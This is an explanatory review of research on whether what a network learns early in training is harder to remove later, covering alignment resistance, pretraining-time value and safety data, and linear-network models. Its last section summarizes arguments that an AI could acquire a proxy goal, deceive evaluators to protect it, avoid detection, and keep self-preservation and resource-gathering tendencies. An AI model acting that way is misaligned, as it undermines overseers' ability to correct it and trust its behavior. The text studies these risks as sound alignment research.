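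The result was the same for oddly spelled words such as BEIGE and PHLEGM. The network learned the early ones much sooner, but it finished with 85% of each group correct.

Zevin and Seidenberg then removed the shared structure by training a smaller network on only 68 words, divided into two lists that shared no letter or sound in the same position. One list had words like COG and HOP, and the other had words like BAD and PAN. For comparison, they rearranged the same 68 words into two lists that did share letters and sounds.

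| Lists | Presentations needed to learn an early word | Presentations needed to learn a late word | Final error, early words | Final error, late words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 242 | 270 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Shared letters and sounds | 262 | 52 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

When the early and late words had nothing in common, the early words kept an advantage, although by the end the network was seeing each late word about 30 times as often as each early one. Recent practice therefore cannot explain the advantage. When the late words shared letters and sounds with the early ones, the network could reuse what it had learned, so the late words needed only a fifth as many presentations as the early ones had, and the early words' final advantage disappeared.

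Later work partly disputes this. Monaghan and Ellis (2010) built a reading model whose vocabulary grew gradually, as a child's does, and its early words kept an advantage. They attribute that advantage to the gradual exposure combined with changes in plasticity. Zevin and Seidenberg trained their network on the late words from the start, though rarely, and this may have been enough to prevent an early-word advantage.

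The role of shared structure has held up better. Lambon Ralph and Ehsan (2006), in *Age of acquisition effects depend on the mapping between representations*, devised a way to compare reading with picture naming in networks. Mermillod (2012) used their method in *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges* and found that timing considerably influenced picture naming, whereas earlier simulations had found only limited effects on reading. Object names are largely arbitrary, so knowing the word for a dog does not help anyone name a chair.

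### The sheer amount of pretraining

In language models, the effect of order is hard to separate from the effect of quantity, because pretraining comes first and also uses far more data than post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this difference in quantity gives pretraining a lasting influence. Alignment here means the post-training that brings a model's behavior into line with its developers' intentions. Ji and colleagues claim that models tend to keep their pretrained behavior ("resistance") and to return to it when further training disturbs them ("rebound").

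Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. Better prediction is therefore the same thing as better compression. Now suppose that a model of limited size has to compress a large pretraining set D₁, a small alignment set D₂ and an even smaller third set D₃ that resembles neither. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the other sets less well. Ji and colleagues proved, under assumptions about how the data are distributed, that the loss on the alignment set grows faster by a factor of roughly

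k = |D₁| / |D₂|

where the bars stand for the size of each set. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the disturbance harms alignment on the order of 10,000 times as fast.

This argument doesn't depend on the order of training. The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the data together and that each set counts in proportion to its size, so the result would be the same if alignment came first. This also makes the theorem a poor description of training in stages, where recent data count for much more than their share. Suppose the pretraining data give a certain reply a probability of 90% and the alignment data give it 10%. If the two sets are pooled at 10,000 to 1, the probability is 89.99%, so alignment would hardly change the model. In practice, a short period of fine-tuning can change a model's replies considerably.

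To test for resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training data. They had each copy answer a set of new prompts. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward alignment) and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers (inverse alignment). If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier than forward alignment.

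In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower for going back to an earlier copy of the model than for going forward to a later one. The smallest difference was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. For Llama2-7B trained on safe answers, the loss was 0.2845 going from the third copy back to the first and 0.2883 going from the first to the third.

The result has simpler explanations than resistance. The two directions used different text, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable answers, which would lower the loss of a model trained on them. A later copy had also already been in the earlier copy's state during training, but not vice versa. And none of the copies was the pretrained model itself, so the experiment only compared stages of fine-tuning.

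To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were near their pretrained state. This is odd, because one would normally expect more training in one direction to protect against training in the other. But training on unsafe answers makes a model less safe whether or not it tends to revert to its pretrained behavior, so the drop in scores alone doesn't show a return to that behavior.

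One of their tests varied the amount of pretraining without changing the order. They used copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and those with more pretraining lost their alignment faster at first. This fits both the idea that quantity matters and the finding of Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile in general.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the return to pretraining more directly. They fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples that produced either the largest gradients or moderate ones. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the large-gradient examples left the model closer to its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the moderate ones) and further from its aligned version (0.25 against 0.17). After training on the large-gradient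 examples, attempts to make the model give harmful answers succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% after the moderate ones and 2.1% before this fine-tuning.

Harmless data can therefore move a model back toward its pretrained behavior. This could reflect a pull from pretraining or ordinary forgetting of recent training, because alignment was the last thing the model learned and losing any of it would bring the model closer to its pretrained version. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the order and the amount of data independently. The bilingual models of Constantinescu and colleagues received equal amounts of both languages and showed no visible pull toward the one they learned first. Moving alignment data earlier in training would test the effect of order on values more directly.

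### Reused, revised or ignored

Recent theoretical work uses diagonal linear networks to describe more exactly what fine-tuning does with inherited features. In these networks, each input feature has its own pair of weights, u and v, and affects the output through their product, β = uv. Because the features never mix, researchers can follow each one separately.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied cases in which many solutions fit the new data perfectly. They showed that when the two layers are almost balanced, gradient descent chooses the solution with the lowest total cost, where the cost of giving a feature the coefficient β is

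- |β| if pretraining did not use the feature
- 0 if pretraining used it with the same sign
- 2|β| if pretraining used it with the opposite sign

Suppose pretraining gave feature A a coefficient of +3 and did not use feature B. In the new data, A and B always have the same value, so only the sum of their coefficients matters. If the data require a sum of +1, the network can use A without penalty, and it lowers A's coefficient to 1. If they require −1, reversing A would carry a penalty of 2 and using B a penalty of only 1, so the network drops A and learns B. If we then add examples in which B varies alone without changing the correct output, the network can no longer use B and has to reverse A. Whether the network reuses, ignores or revises an inherited feature therefore depends on what the new data require and which alternatives they allow.

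In this model, a feature gains its advantage from having been learned at all, and strengthening it further adds little. If pretraining had given A a coefficient of 300, the network would make the same choices, because the size of an inherited coefficient enters only as a small correction.

The theory also predicts that a network can drop a feature with the wrong sign almost immediately, but that the feature has to accumulate twice as much gradient as a new one before it becomes active again with the right sign. Reversing a feature therefore takes twice as long as learning a new one when the gradients are equally strong.

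A bad inheritance is less costly in terms of data. When the data contain no noise, the number of examples the network needs to find the right solution is roughly proportional to

s + f + m ln d

where d is the number of features, s the number that matter for the new task, f the number of irrelevant features inherited from pretraining, and m the number of relevant ones that are missing or have the wrong sign. With 10,000 features, of which 50 matter, the formula gives about 510 if pretraining supplied none of them and 96 if it supplied 45 correctly. If it supplied all 50 with the wrong sign, the formula again gives 510, so the network is no worse off by this measure than if it had learned nothing.

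Irrelevant inherited features are more persistent. Training does not penalize keeping them, so the network has no built-in tendency to remove them. They can remain when the data are noisy, and Declèves and colleagues note that more examples do not always solve the problem.

How much a network reuses also depends on its weights before pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies diagonal networks whose output is reset to zero before fine-tuning while the first-layer weights are kept. Fine-tuning does not use the pretrained features for some initial weights and reuses them almost unchanged for others. When it reuses them, the penalty on a coefficient β is β²/|β₀|, where β₀ is its pretrained value. Strength matters in this case, since a feature that pretraining made four times as strong receives a quarter of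 the penalty for the same β.

Between these extremes, a network can both reuse its old features and refine them. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers favors this, although no setting maximizes both the reuse and the selective use of features. Anguita and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer image classifier, pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two. Shrinking the initial weights of the earlier layers improved accuracy on new pictures after fine-tuning, though accuracy did not rise steadily with the amount of shrinking. So networks trained on the same data in the same order can still differ in how they use their early learning.

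### How much order can explain

Zevin and Seidenberg give the cleanest estimate of the effect of order, because they matched the amount of practice and swapped which words came first. Learning words early lowered their final error by about a third when the early and late words had nothing in common, but had no effect when they shared letters and sounds. For the easy and hard features, order explained part of the difference in representation, though how much depends on the measure. Ji and colleagues' experiments don't provide an estimate for language models, because pretraining always came before alignment and was always larger.

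These causes overlap, since a common or simple feature may dominate partly because the network learns it sooner. Order matters most when the competitors are otherwise equal. In a deep linear network with two identical pathways, for example, briefly blocking one early in training was enough to determine which one dominated. If an early habit is also simple, common and useful, its survival is weak evidence that learning it first made a difference.

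## Does it matter when values enter a language model's training?

Developers usually wait until post-training to teach a language model values. In 2026, several groups tried teaching them earlier and reached conflicting conclusions about when to begin. One group's models made the best choices in moral dilemmas when this teaching started with the first token. Another group's models were safest on several tests when it waited until at least a fifth of pretraining was over. A third group got nearly the full benefit from documents added at the very end. These experiments changed other things along with the timing and measured different kinds of behavior, which explains much of the conflict.

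### Reflections from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, make the strongest case for introducing values early in training. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out how the model should behave, and had another model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents in light of it. They inserted each reflection at a random point in its document. Measured by length, half of the annotated documents were harmful and half were harmless. The reflections totalled 2.7 billion tokens, about 0.55% of the training text.

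The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, a third in both stages and a fourth not at all. The midtraining-only model was given the annotated documents again but learned only from the reflections in them, so it ended up learning from exactly the same tokens as the model trained on reflections throughout. All the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant reflected in a similar style.

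One of the tests consisted of moral dilemmas that no training data addressed. In one example, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug relied on fabricated results, and it can either report this or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. Hiding it counts as the risky choice because it is deceptive. The model with reflections throughout favored the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining-only model, which did no better than the model without reflections. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two models ranked learning and creativity highest.

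In smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. On the harder questions of a test about the constitution, the gap grew from about 7 points in the smaller models to 14 in the larger ones. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models also trained on five times as much text, so either the size or the extra text could explain the wider gaps.

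The results for harmful requests were different. Minder and colleagues tried eight sets of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Every model trained on reflections resisted the jailbreaks better than the one trained without them, but the midtraining-only model did at least as well as the one trained on reflections throughout. The researchers suspect that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

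After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model made worse choices in the dilemmas, but the models that had read reflections from the start kept their lead. Refusals were more fragile. On one set of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training largely prevented both kinds of damage.

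However, the early values improved choices in the dilemmas only if post-training used the same reflective style. When post-training used the same prompts but ordinary answers, most of the benefit disappeared. Minder and colleagues describe this as a failure to connect the assistant with the character that pretraining had created.

The midtraining-only model also learned its reflections in smaller steps, because the learning rate fell during midtraining in this experiment. A falling learning rate accounted for most of the lasting harm from blurred pictures in Pawlak's image classifiers, and it could account for part of the gap here.

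### Waiting for part of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. Until then, the models were trained only on text without harmful material. Once introduced, the safety data continued to the end of training. It included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one version, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text.

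The tag makes possible a cautious way of generating text called SafeBeam. The model develops ten candidate continuations side by side, and the program discards the half that the model thinks most likely to lead to the warning tag. Sam and colleagues compared this with ordinary sampling, and the best starting point depended on the test:

| Test | Best time to start |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, before post-training | After 20% or 60% |
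| Ordinary sampling, after post-training | After 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after further fine-tuning on mathematics | After about 20% |
| SafeBeam, at each of the three stages above | From the start |
| SafeBeam, against attack text optimized by computer | After 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam benefits from an early start because it works only if the model has learned to link the tag reliably with harmful content. In support of this, Sam and colleagues found that the earlier the safety data began, the more easily a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the last layer's activity. For ordinary sampling, they suggest that a model needs a general grasp of language before safety training can build on it, but they did not test this.

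Models that started on safety data earlier also trained on more of it. Safety data was in the mix for all 600 billion tokens if a model began at once, for 480 billion if it began after 20% of training, and for 240 billion if it began after 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that timing must matter too, because more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. Their results do rule out the idea that more is always better. But they tested each starting time with only one amount, so if an intermediate amount works best, an intermediate start will appear best even if timing has no effect. They could have separated the two by making the safety data 2.5 times as dense for the model that began after 60%, so that it trained on as much as the model that began at once.

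Delaying safety training also changed the models' knowledge, since those that started it late had trained for a long time without any text about harmful subjects. The reported variation comes from sampling each model's answers five times, so it doesn't show how much separately trained models would differ. Minder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that earlier safety training makes models more robust, but only some of its tests support that.

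### Stories about AIs, added late

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, much of it about AIs that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They supplemented some of the training data with invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well.

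They tested the models with 4,174 questions that offered a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Before post-training, a model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on questions about scenarios the documents covered. A model trained with the documents throughout did so 9% of the time. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40% for the model without the added documents and 6% for the model with them.

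To study timing, Tice and colleagues also added the documents only in midtraining, or only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them from these documents. Before post-training, the later the documents were added, the more they changed a model's choices. After post-training, adding them only in the final stage no longer had the largest effect. The model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the final stage. The first model had trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, about 11 times as many as the second. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so the two-point gap may be due to chance.

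The researchers also trained a model on documents about AIs that behave badly, to test more directly whether an early tendency is hard to remove. Spread throughout training, these documents raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered. After post-training, though, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained without added documents. When the researchers added such documents only late in training, some of the increase remained after post-training.

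Entrenchment would predict the opposite. The model that read the bad examples throughout training read as many of them in midtraining as the late-only models did, so the early exposure seems to have made the tendency easier to remove. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training has a clearer target when a model has learned early to recognize bad behavior.

Late documents worked well here, but late reflections made no difference on the dilemmas of Minder and colleagues. One likely reason is that Tice and colleagues wrote, on average, about 2,800 documents for every scenario in the main set of questions, whereas the reflections commented on ordinary web pages and had little to do with the dilemmas. The learning rate may also have contributed, because Tice and colleagues raised it again at the start of midtraining, so their late documents could change the weights more.

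### Dividing the same data between two stages

A developer with limited special data has to decide whether to use some of it in pretraining or save it all for post-training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues studied this choice using a model with 135 million weights, about 10 billion tokens of general text and up to 300 million tokens of music texts. They mixed none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the music texts into pretraining and used the rest in post-training, showing each model every music text exactly once. They then fine-tuned every model on chemistry.

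The more of the music a model had read in pretraining, the worse it predicted music right after post-training. But after reading the chemistry, models that had read some of the music in pretraining predicted it better than those that had read it all in post-training. In another version, the models could repeat the music in post-training until they stopped improving. Models that had read some of it in pretraining predicted it no better before the chemistry, but still retained more of it afterwards. A developer who tested the models only at the end of post-training would have missed this benefit.

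A model with 1 billion weights showed similar gains in retention, except with one collection of instructions and answers, for which early exposure did not noticeably improve the balance between remembering the old material and learning the new. Early exposure did improve it for a broader collection of the same kind, which included some safety data. None of these experiments measured values separately.

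Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a published model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned its assistant version on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of its post-training examples. Among examples that the assistant had predicted equally well before fine-tuning, it forgot those that were already familiar to the pretrained model about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones. But familiar examples may also be simpler or more common, which could explain the difference.

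Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network in which fine-tuning overwrites shared features but leaves specialized ones intact. If music makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data, a music-only feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ, and the network learns it if αβ is large enough. Without any music in pretraining, the feature stays at zero. By the growth law, it cannot leave zero in post-training either, so post-training has to rely on the shared features.

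In a real network, the missing feature would start near zero rather than exactly at zero, so enough post-training could still build it. The argument also does not depend on when in pretraining the music appears, as long as the network learns it alongside general text.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each experiment compared.

| Study | When the special data appeared | Same total amount? | What did best |
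|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Throughout, or in midtraining only | Yes | Throughout for dilemmas; midtraining at least as good for jailbreaks |
| Sam and colleagues | From 0%, 20% or 60% until the end | No | Different starts for different tests |
| Tice and colleagues | Throughout, in midtraining only, or in a final stage only | No | Late before post-training; throughout, by a little, afterwards |
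| Feng and colleagues | Partly in pretraining, or all in post-training | Yes | All in post-training at first; partly in pretraining after more fine-tuning |

Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers test a model right after teaching it or after it has trained on something else. Recent data have the advantage at first, as overwriting would predict, but the advantage shrinks or disappears with further training. Feng and colleagues saw this with music, and Tice and colleagues saw it when post-training reversed the ranking of their models. Sam and colleagues' results fit this pattern too. Under ordinary sampling, starting after 60% was among the best options before the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics, but starting earlier was better afterward.

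The behavior being tested also matters. Post-training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a late reminder may be enough for refusal. In the dilemmas, a model must apply a principle to a situation it has never met. When Minder and colleagues raised the share of safety conversations in post-training from 0% to 60%, resistance to jailbreaks improved but choices in the dilemmas hardly changed. The values tested in the dilemmas may have to form as the model comes to understand the situations they apply to.

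That would be a reason to teach values in many contexts over a long period. These experiments don't settle whether it is also a reason to teach them early.

### Early or spread out?

None of the four studies includes a model that was trained on the special data early and then not again before post-training. Minder and colleagues placed reflections from the first token to the last, and Sam and colleagues kept including safety data once they had started. A model trained this way sees the data early, but it is also trained on the behavior at every later stage, as its knowledge grows. Minder and colleagues compare timing effects such as theirs to critical periods in image classifiers, but those experiments removed the blur partway through training, and the four studies have no similar condition.

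*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a larger version of the same problem. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, inserting a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of about a hundred words. A comparison model learned to give such verdicts only in post-training. The first model recognized 91% of unsafe answers and the comparison model 80%. When the researchers fine-tuned both on harmful answers, the comparison model soon stopped giving verdicts, while the first mostly continued. But the first model had seen vastly more verdicts, in far more varied text, so the comparison cannot show that learning them early made them more durable.

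Even this much practice did not make the behavior permanent. In the main test, the researchers mixed about 30 original post-training examples into the harmful data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Removing both aids raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the harmful fine-tuning from 7% to 79.5%.

Spreading data out over training can help for reasons unrelated to values. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) mixed small specialist collections into 200 billion tokens of pretraining for a model with 1 billion weights, then fine-tuned it on the same collections. With 300 million tokens of chemistry, music or mathematical proofs, this lowered the final prediction error by 0.8% to 2% compared with fine-tuning alone. Because the collection was mixed with general text, the model could train on it more than 30 times with less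 overfitting than repetition causes in fine-tuning. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning stage did not eliminate the difference.

With only 30 million tokens of music, however, it was better to add the music in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining than to spread it from the start. Baek and colleagues attribute this to too much repetition in the longer run, but that cannot be the whole reason, because adding the music late was better even when both versions repeated it equally. The late version used 1% music, and one of the versions that spread it from the start used 0.1% over ten times as many tokens, so both contained 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes through the collection.

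### Experiments that change the order

Two studies outside the debate over values come closer to testing the effect of training early. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes models that trained on abstract data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining, and then on question answering. Abstract training at the beginning gave gains that lasted through language pretraining. Inserting it partway gave smaller gains, and adding it afterwards gave none on average, even at the best learning rate tried. The models in the first group saw the abstract data only at the start, but it taught a skill that later learning could build on, and a value may have to last without that support.

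Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied something closer to a norm, though in very small networks. They trained four-layer networks on sentences describing invented people, with five rules about which descriptions could go together. For example, anyone named Alice had to be a builder. Some training sentences broke the rules. The share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining in one schedule and fell from 80% to 5% in another. Every network then trained for a while on sentences that followed the rules.

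Almost all the networks stopped breaking the rules when they wrote freely, whichever schedule they had followed. The researchers then gave them sentence openings that triggered one particular rule. Networks that had seen most of the violations early in pretraining gave more probability to rule-breaking endings than networks that had seen most of them late. The early group did as badly as networks trained throughout on data in which 80% of the sentences broke the rules, while the late group did as well as networks for which the share was always 5%.

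The result is the opposite of what we would expect if the most recent data decided the outcome. Because the two schedules mirrored each other and the later training was identical, the experiment shows that the order of training caused the entrenchment. The difference did not appear at all in free writing, so a test that used only free writing would have missed it. But the networks saw only 1,200 different sentences, repeated for 800 epochs of pretraining, which is very unlike how a language model learns. Following five rules about names and jobs is also very different from having values.

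In a second task, Bruijns and colleagues examined what makes a behavior easy to remove without side effects. A two-layer network was trained to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the preceding examples. For some networks, one kind of copying made up 90% of the data at first and 50% by the end. These networks learned the two kinds one after the other and handled them in partly separate components. Others were trained on an even mixture throughout and, if they learned the task at all, handled both kinds in the same component.

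The researchers then trained the networks to refuse one kind of copying. Networks with separate pathways still did the other kind, but those with a shared pathway wrongly refused that too for a time. The order in which the networks learned the two kinds made no difference. A constant mixture of 85% to 15% also worked, because the network still learned the more common kind first. The benefit came from learning the two kinds at different times, and learning one early gave it no special protection.

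### What would isolate earliness

A controlled test would train every model on the same value documents at the same density and change only when they appear. One group could train on them in the first fifth of pretraining, another in the middle fifth and a third in the last. At all other times these groups would train on neutral documents of the same length, as a control group would throughout. The learning rate should stay constant, because a falling rate would make the early group learn from the value documents in larger steps. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a falling rate to see how much it adds to the effect of timing.

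The experiment also needs to control for recency, because the last group would have just finished training on the value documents when pretraining ends. Researchers should therefore also test each group after the same amount of ordinary text following its own period, which means training the last group for longer. Testing at an equal delay would show whether early learning lasts better. Developers could still use the results from the end of pretraining to see which schedule gives the better model, whatever the reason.

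All the groups would then get the same post-training. The researchers would bring the models to the point where they showed the values equally strongly, then fine-tune them toward the opposite values and measure resistance by counting the updates needed to reverse the behavior. They could also teach two values at different times and swap which came first between runs, as in the experiment with early and late words.

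Such an experiment would take a lot of computing time. Each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI training, so four groups of three models each would take about 240,000 hours. Starting the later groups from the control models' checkpoints could save some of this time. Smaller models would need less time but might not show the effect, since the gap on the dilemmas was small in Minder and colleagues' smaller models.

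The early group may also stop showing the values simply because nothing in later training exercises them. Harwani and Zheng kept some of the earlier material in the second stage of their experiments because, without it, some models forgot what they had learned in the first stage. The researchers should therefore also test for savings, by checking whether the early group afterwards relearns the values faster than the control group learns them.

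## Would a tendency shared by many tasks be harder to remove?

Developers chose the values in those experiments. A model also picks up tendencies that nobody set out to teach, because they help it score well on many tasks. The worry about such tendencies comes down to a short argument:

1. Training rewards some tendencies in a large share of its tasks, and a network learns these shared tendencies early.
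2. What a network learns early is harder to change than what it learns late.
3. Some shared tendencies are dangerous in the wrong place. Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open help with almost any goal, including goals that a model's developers would reject.
4. Later safety training would therefore have more trouble removing these tendencies than removing narrow habits.

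Theory gives some support to the premise that networks learn shared tendencies earlier, since a deep linear network learns a response sooner when more tasks call for it, although some optimizers remove this effect. The premise that early learning is harder to remove is more doubtful, because early learning has lasted in some experiments and vanished in others. A tendency that many tasks reward may also be hard to remove because those tasks keep rewarding it, regardless of when the model first learned it.

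### Who argues for it, and who doubts it

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), comes closest to defending the second premise. They call training path-dependent if small changes to the process can greatly change how the final model behaves in new situations. If training works this way, they argue, intervening early can be a powerful way to shape a model. The order in which the model learns features would also matter, partly because a feature learned early can remove the need for another, as the winning pathway does in a deep linear network.

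Hubinger applied the idea to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argued that researchers know too little about which solutions training favors, and so considered one scenario with high path dependence and one with low. *Distillation of How likely is deceptive alignment* summarizes the high-path-dependence scenario. Early in training, the model acquires a proxy goal, which tends to go along with high reward but is not what the developers intended. Later it learns enough about its own training to infer that good behavior will protect this goal. It then stops making the mistakes that would have led training to correct the goal.

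In the scenario with low path dependence, the outcome depends on the kind of solution training favors, such as a simple one, and hardly at all on the route training takes. Hubinger thought deception was likely in this scenario too, so the concern about deception does not depend on the second premise.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed a similar idea, that a model's goals might "crystallize" once it behaves well in order to protect them. The goals would then last because there is no error left for training to correct, which is also why the losing pathway in a linear network never catches up. But a goal acquired late would last just as well, provided the model had it when the errors stopped. The networks in the critical-period experiments had no understanding of their own training, so we can't tell from them whether a model would protect its goals in this way.

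Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *The shard theory of human values* (2022) suggests another way for an early lead to grow. In their account, reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to it. A small child who enjoys juice develops a "shard", an influence on behavior that becomes active when juice is near and steers the child toward more of it. Early shards therefore influence which experiences come next, and those experiences strengthen the shards further. Something similar can happen to reinforcement-learning agents, which gather their own data, but not in ordinary pretraining, where the text is the same whatever the model does.

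In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, published on Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra considers a model trained on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. Cotra asks whether it would end up honest or would do whatever earns the most reward, including exploiting its evaluators' biases and ignorance. If deceiving evaluators sometimes earns more reward, training keeps favoring a model that deceives them when it can get away with it. Testing for bad behavior and training it away may then teach the model only to avoid detection. In this account, the tendency lasts because training keeps rewarding it, so it need not have been learned early.

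Each step of this argument is open to doubt. In a comment on Hubinger's essay, Robert Kirk suggested that alignment may be easier to reach early, while the model is less capable. If so, a good goal could be learned first and gain whatever persistence comes with that. Training also has plenty of time to correct a proxy goal before the model understands enough to protect it, and adjusting a goal slightly may be an easier change than building a deceptive strategy around it. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, warns that arguments about the path of training may be irrelevant, because training may arrive at much the same model by any route. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent and estimates each update from a small sample of the data.)

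Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Pretraining text contains a lot of bad behavior, and post-training has evidently restrained most of it. This is only weak evidence against strong entrenchment, because current models may not yet have the long-term goals that the argument is about.

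### Opposing a tendency everywhere

A deep linear network shows what would happen if developers trained against a tendency in every task that had rewarded it. The target for the mode drops to zero, and by the growth law the mode then fades at a rate proportional to the square of its strength. If it starts at K₀, its strength after a time t is

K = 1 / (1/K₀ + 2t/τ)

If the early mode again starts at strength 10 and the late one at 2, they fall to 0.48 and 0.40 after 1τ of opposition. After 10τ, both are at about 0.05. The longer the opposition lasts, the less the original strengths matter, so coming first gives the early mode no lasting protection.

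Both modes leave traces that speed up relearning. If the developers restore the original target after 1τ, the early mode regains half its strength in 0.15τ, compared with 0.35τ when starting from 0.01. The late mode takes 0.35τ instead of 1.32τ. The traces therefore cut the learning time by more than half for the early mode and by nearly three quarters for the late one.

The traces last because training toward a target of zero reduces the mode more and more slowly as it fades. Reducing the early mode to 0.01 this way takes about 50τ, but only about 0.31τ if the developers instead train the network toward the opposite response, with a target of −10. In this network, at least, teaching a replacement is much faster than training the old response toward zero. A real network may keep more than the equation implies, since Luo and colleagues found that representations can far outlast the behavior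 they support.

### Correcting it in one place

Developers usually can't train against a useful tendency in every task. They want a model to persist with a difficult proof but stop when someone tells it to. A small example shows what happens when they correct a tendency in one task and keep it in others.

Suppose a network has nine tasks, and its output on task i is

u + v_i

where u is a weight that all the tasks share and v_i belongs to task i alone. Every weight starts at zero, and every task calls for an output of 1. An error on any task moves u, but only an error on task i moves v_i. The shared weight therefore grows nine times as fast as the others, and training ends with u at 0.9 and each v_i at 0.1.

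The developers now want an output of 0 on task 1 and still want 1 on the other eight, and they train on all nine together. Task 1 pulls u down, but as soon as u falls, the other eight tasks produce errors that push it back up. Training ends with u at 0.8 and v_1 at −0.8. The correction looks complete on task 1, where the output is exactly 0, but only because the task-specific weight v_1 cancels the shared tendency, which is almost as strong as before. A tenth task that used u and had no weight of its own yet would have an output of 0.8.

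If the developers train only on task 1, nothing pushes u back up, so it falls to 0.4 and v_1 falls to −0.4. The shared tendency is much weaker, but the outputs on the other eight tasks have also dropped from 1 to 0.5, which nobody wanted. The table shows how strong the shared tendency remains after the developers correct more of the tasks.

| Tasks corrected to 0 | Shared weight u if training on the other tasks continues | Shared weight u if it doesn't |
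|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

The order of learning does not affect the masking. Each error changes u and one of the v_i by the same amount, so the difference between u and the sum of all the v_i never changes. It starts at zero and is still zero after all nine tasks have reached 1. A fresh network that trains on the final targets from the start, and never learns the response on task 1, therefore ends with the same weights, 0.8 and −0.8. Since the weights match, the early learning is not entrenched, and the shared tendency survives because eight tasks still support it.

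Earlier training does matter when later training leaves out the other tasks. A fresh network trained only to give 0 on task 1 would leave u at zero, whereas the experienced network ends with u at 0.4. The later data don't constrain the network's outputs on the other eight tasks, so what it learned about them earlier can remain. Declèves and colleagues found something similar in their linear networks, where inherited features that the new task did not need could survive fine-tuning.

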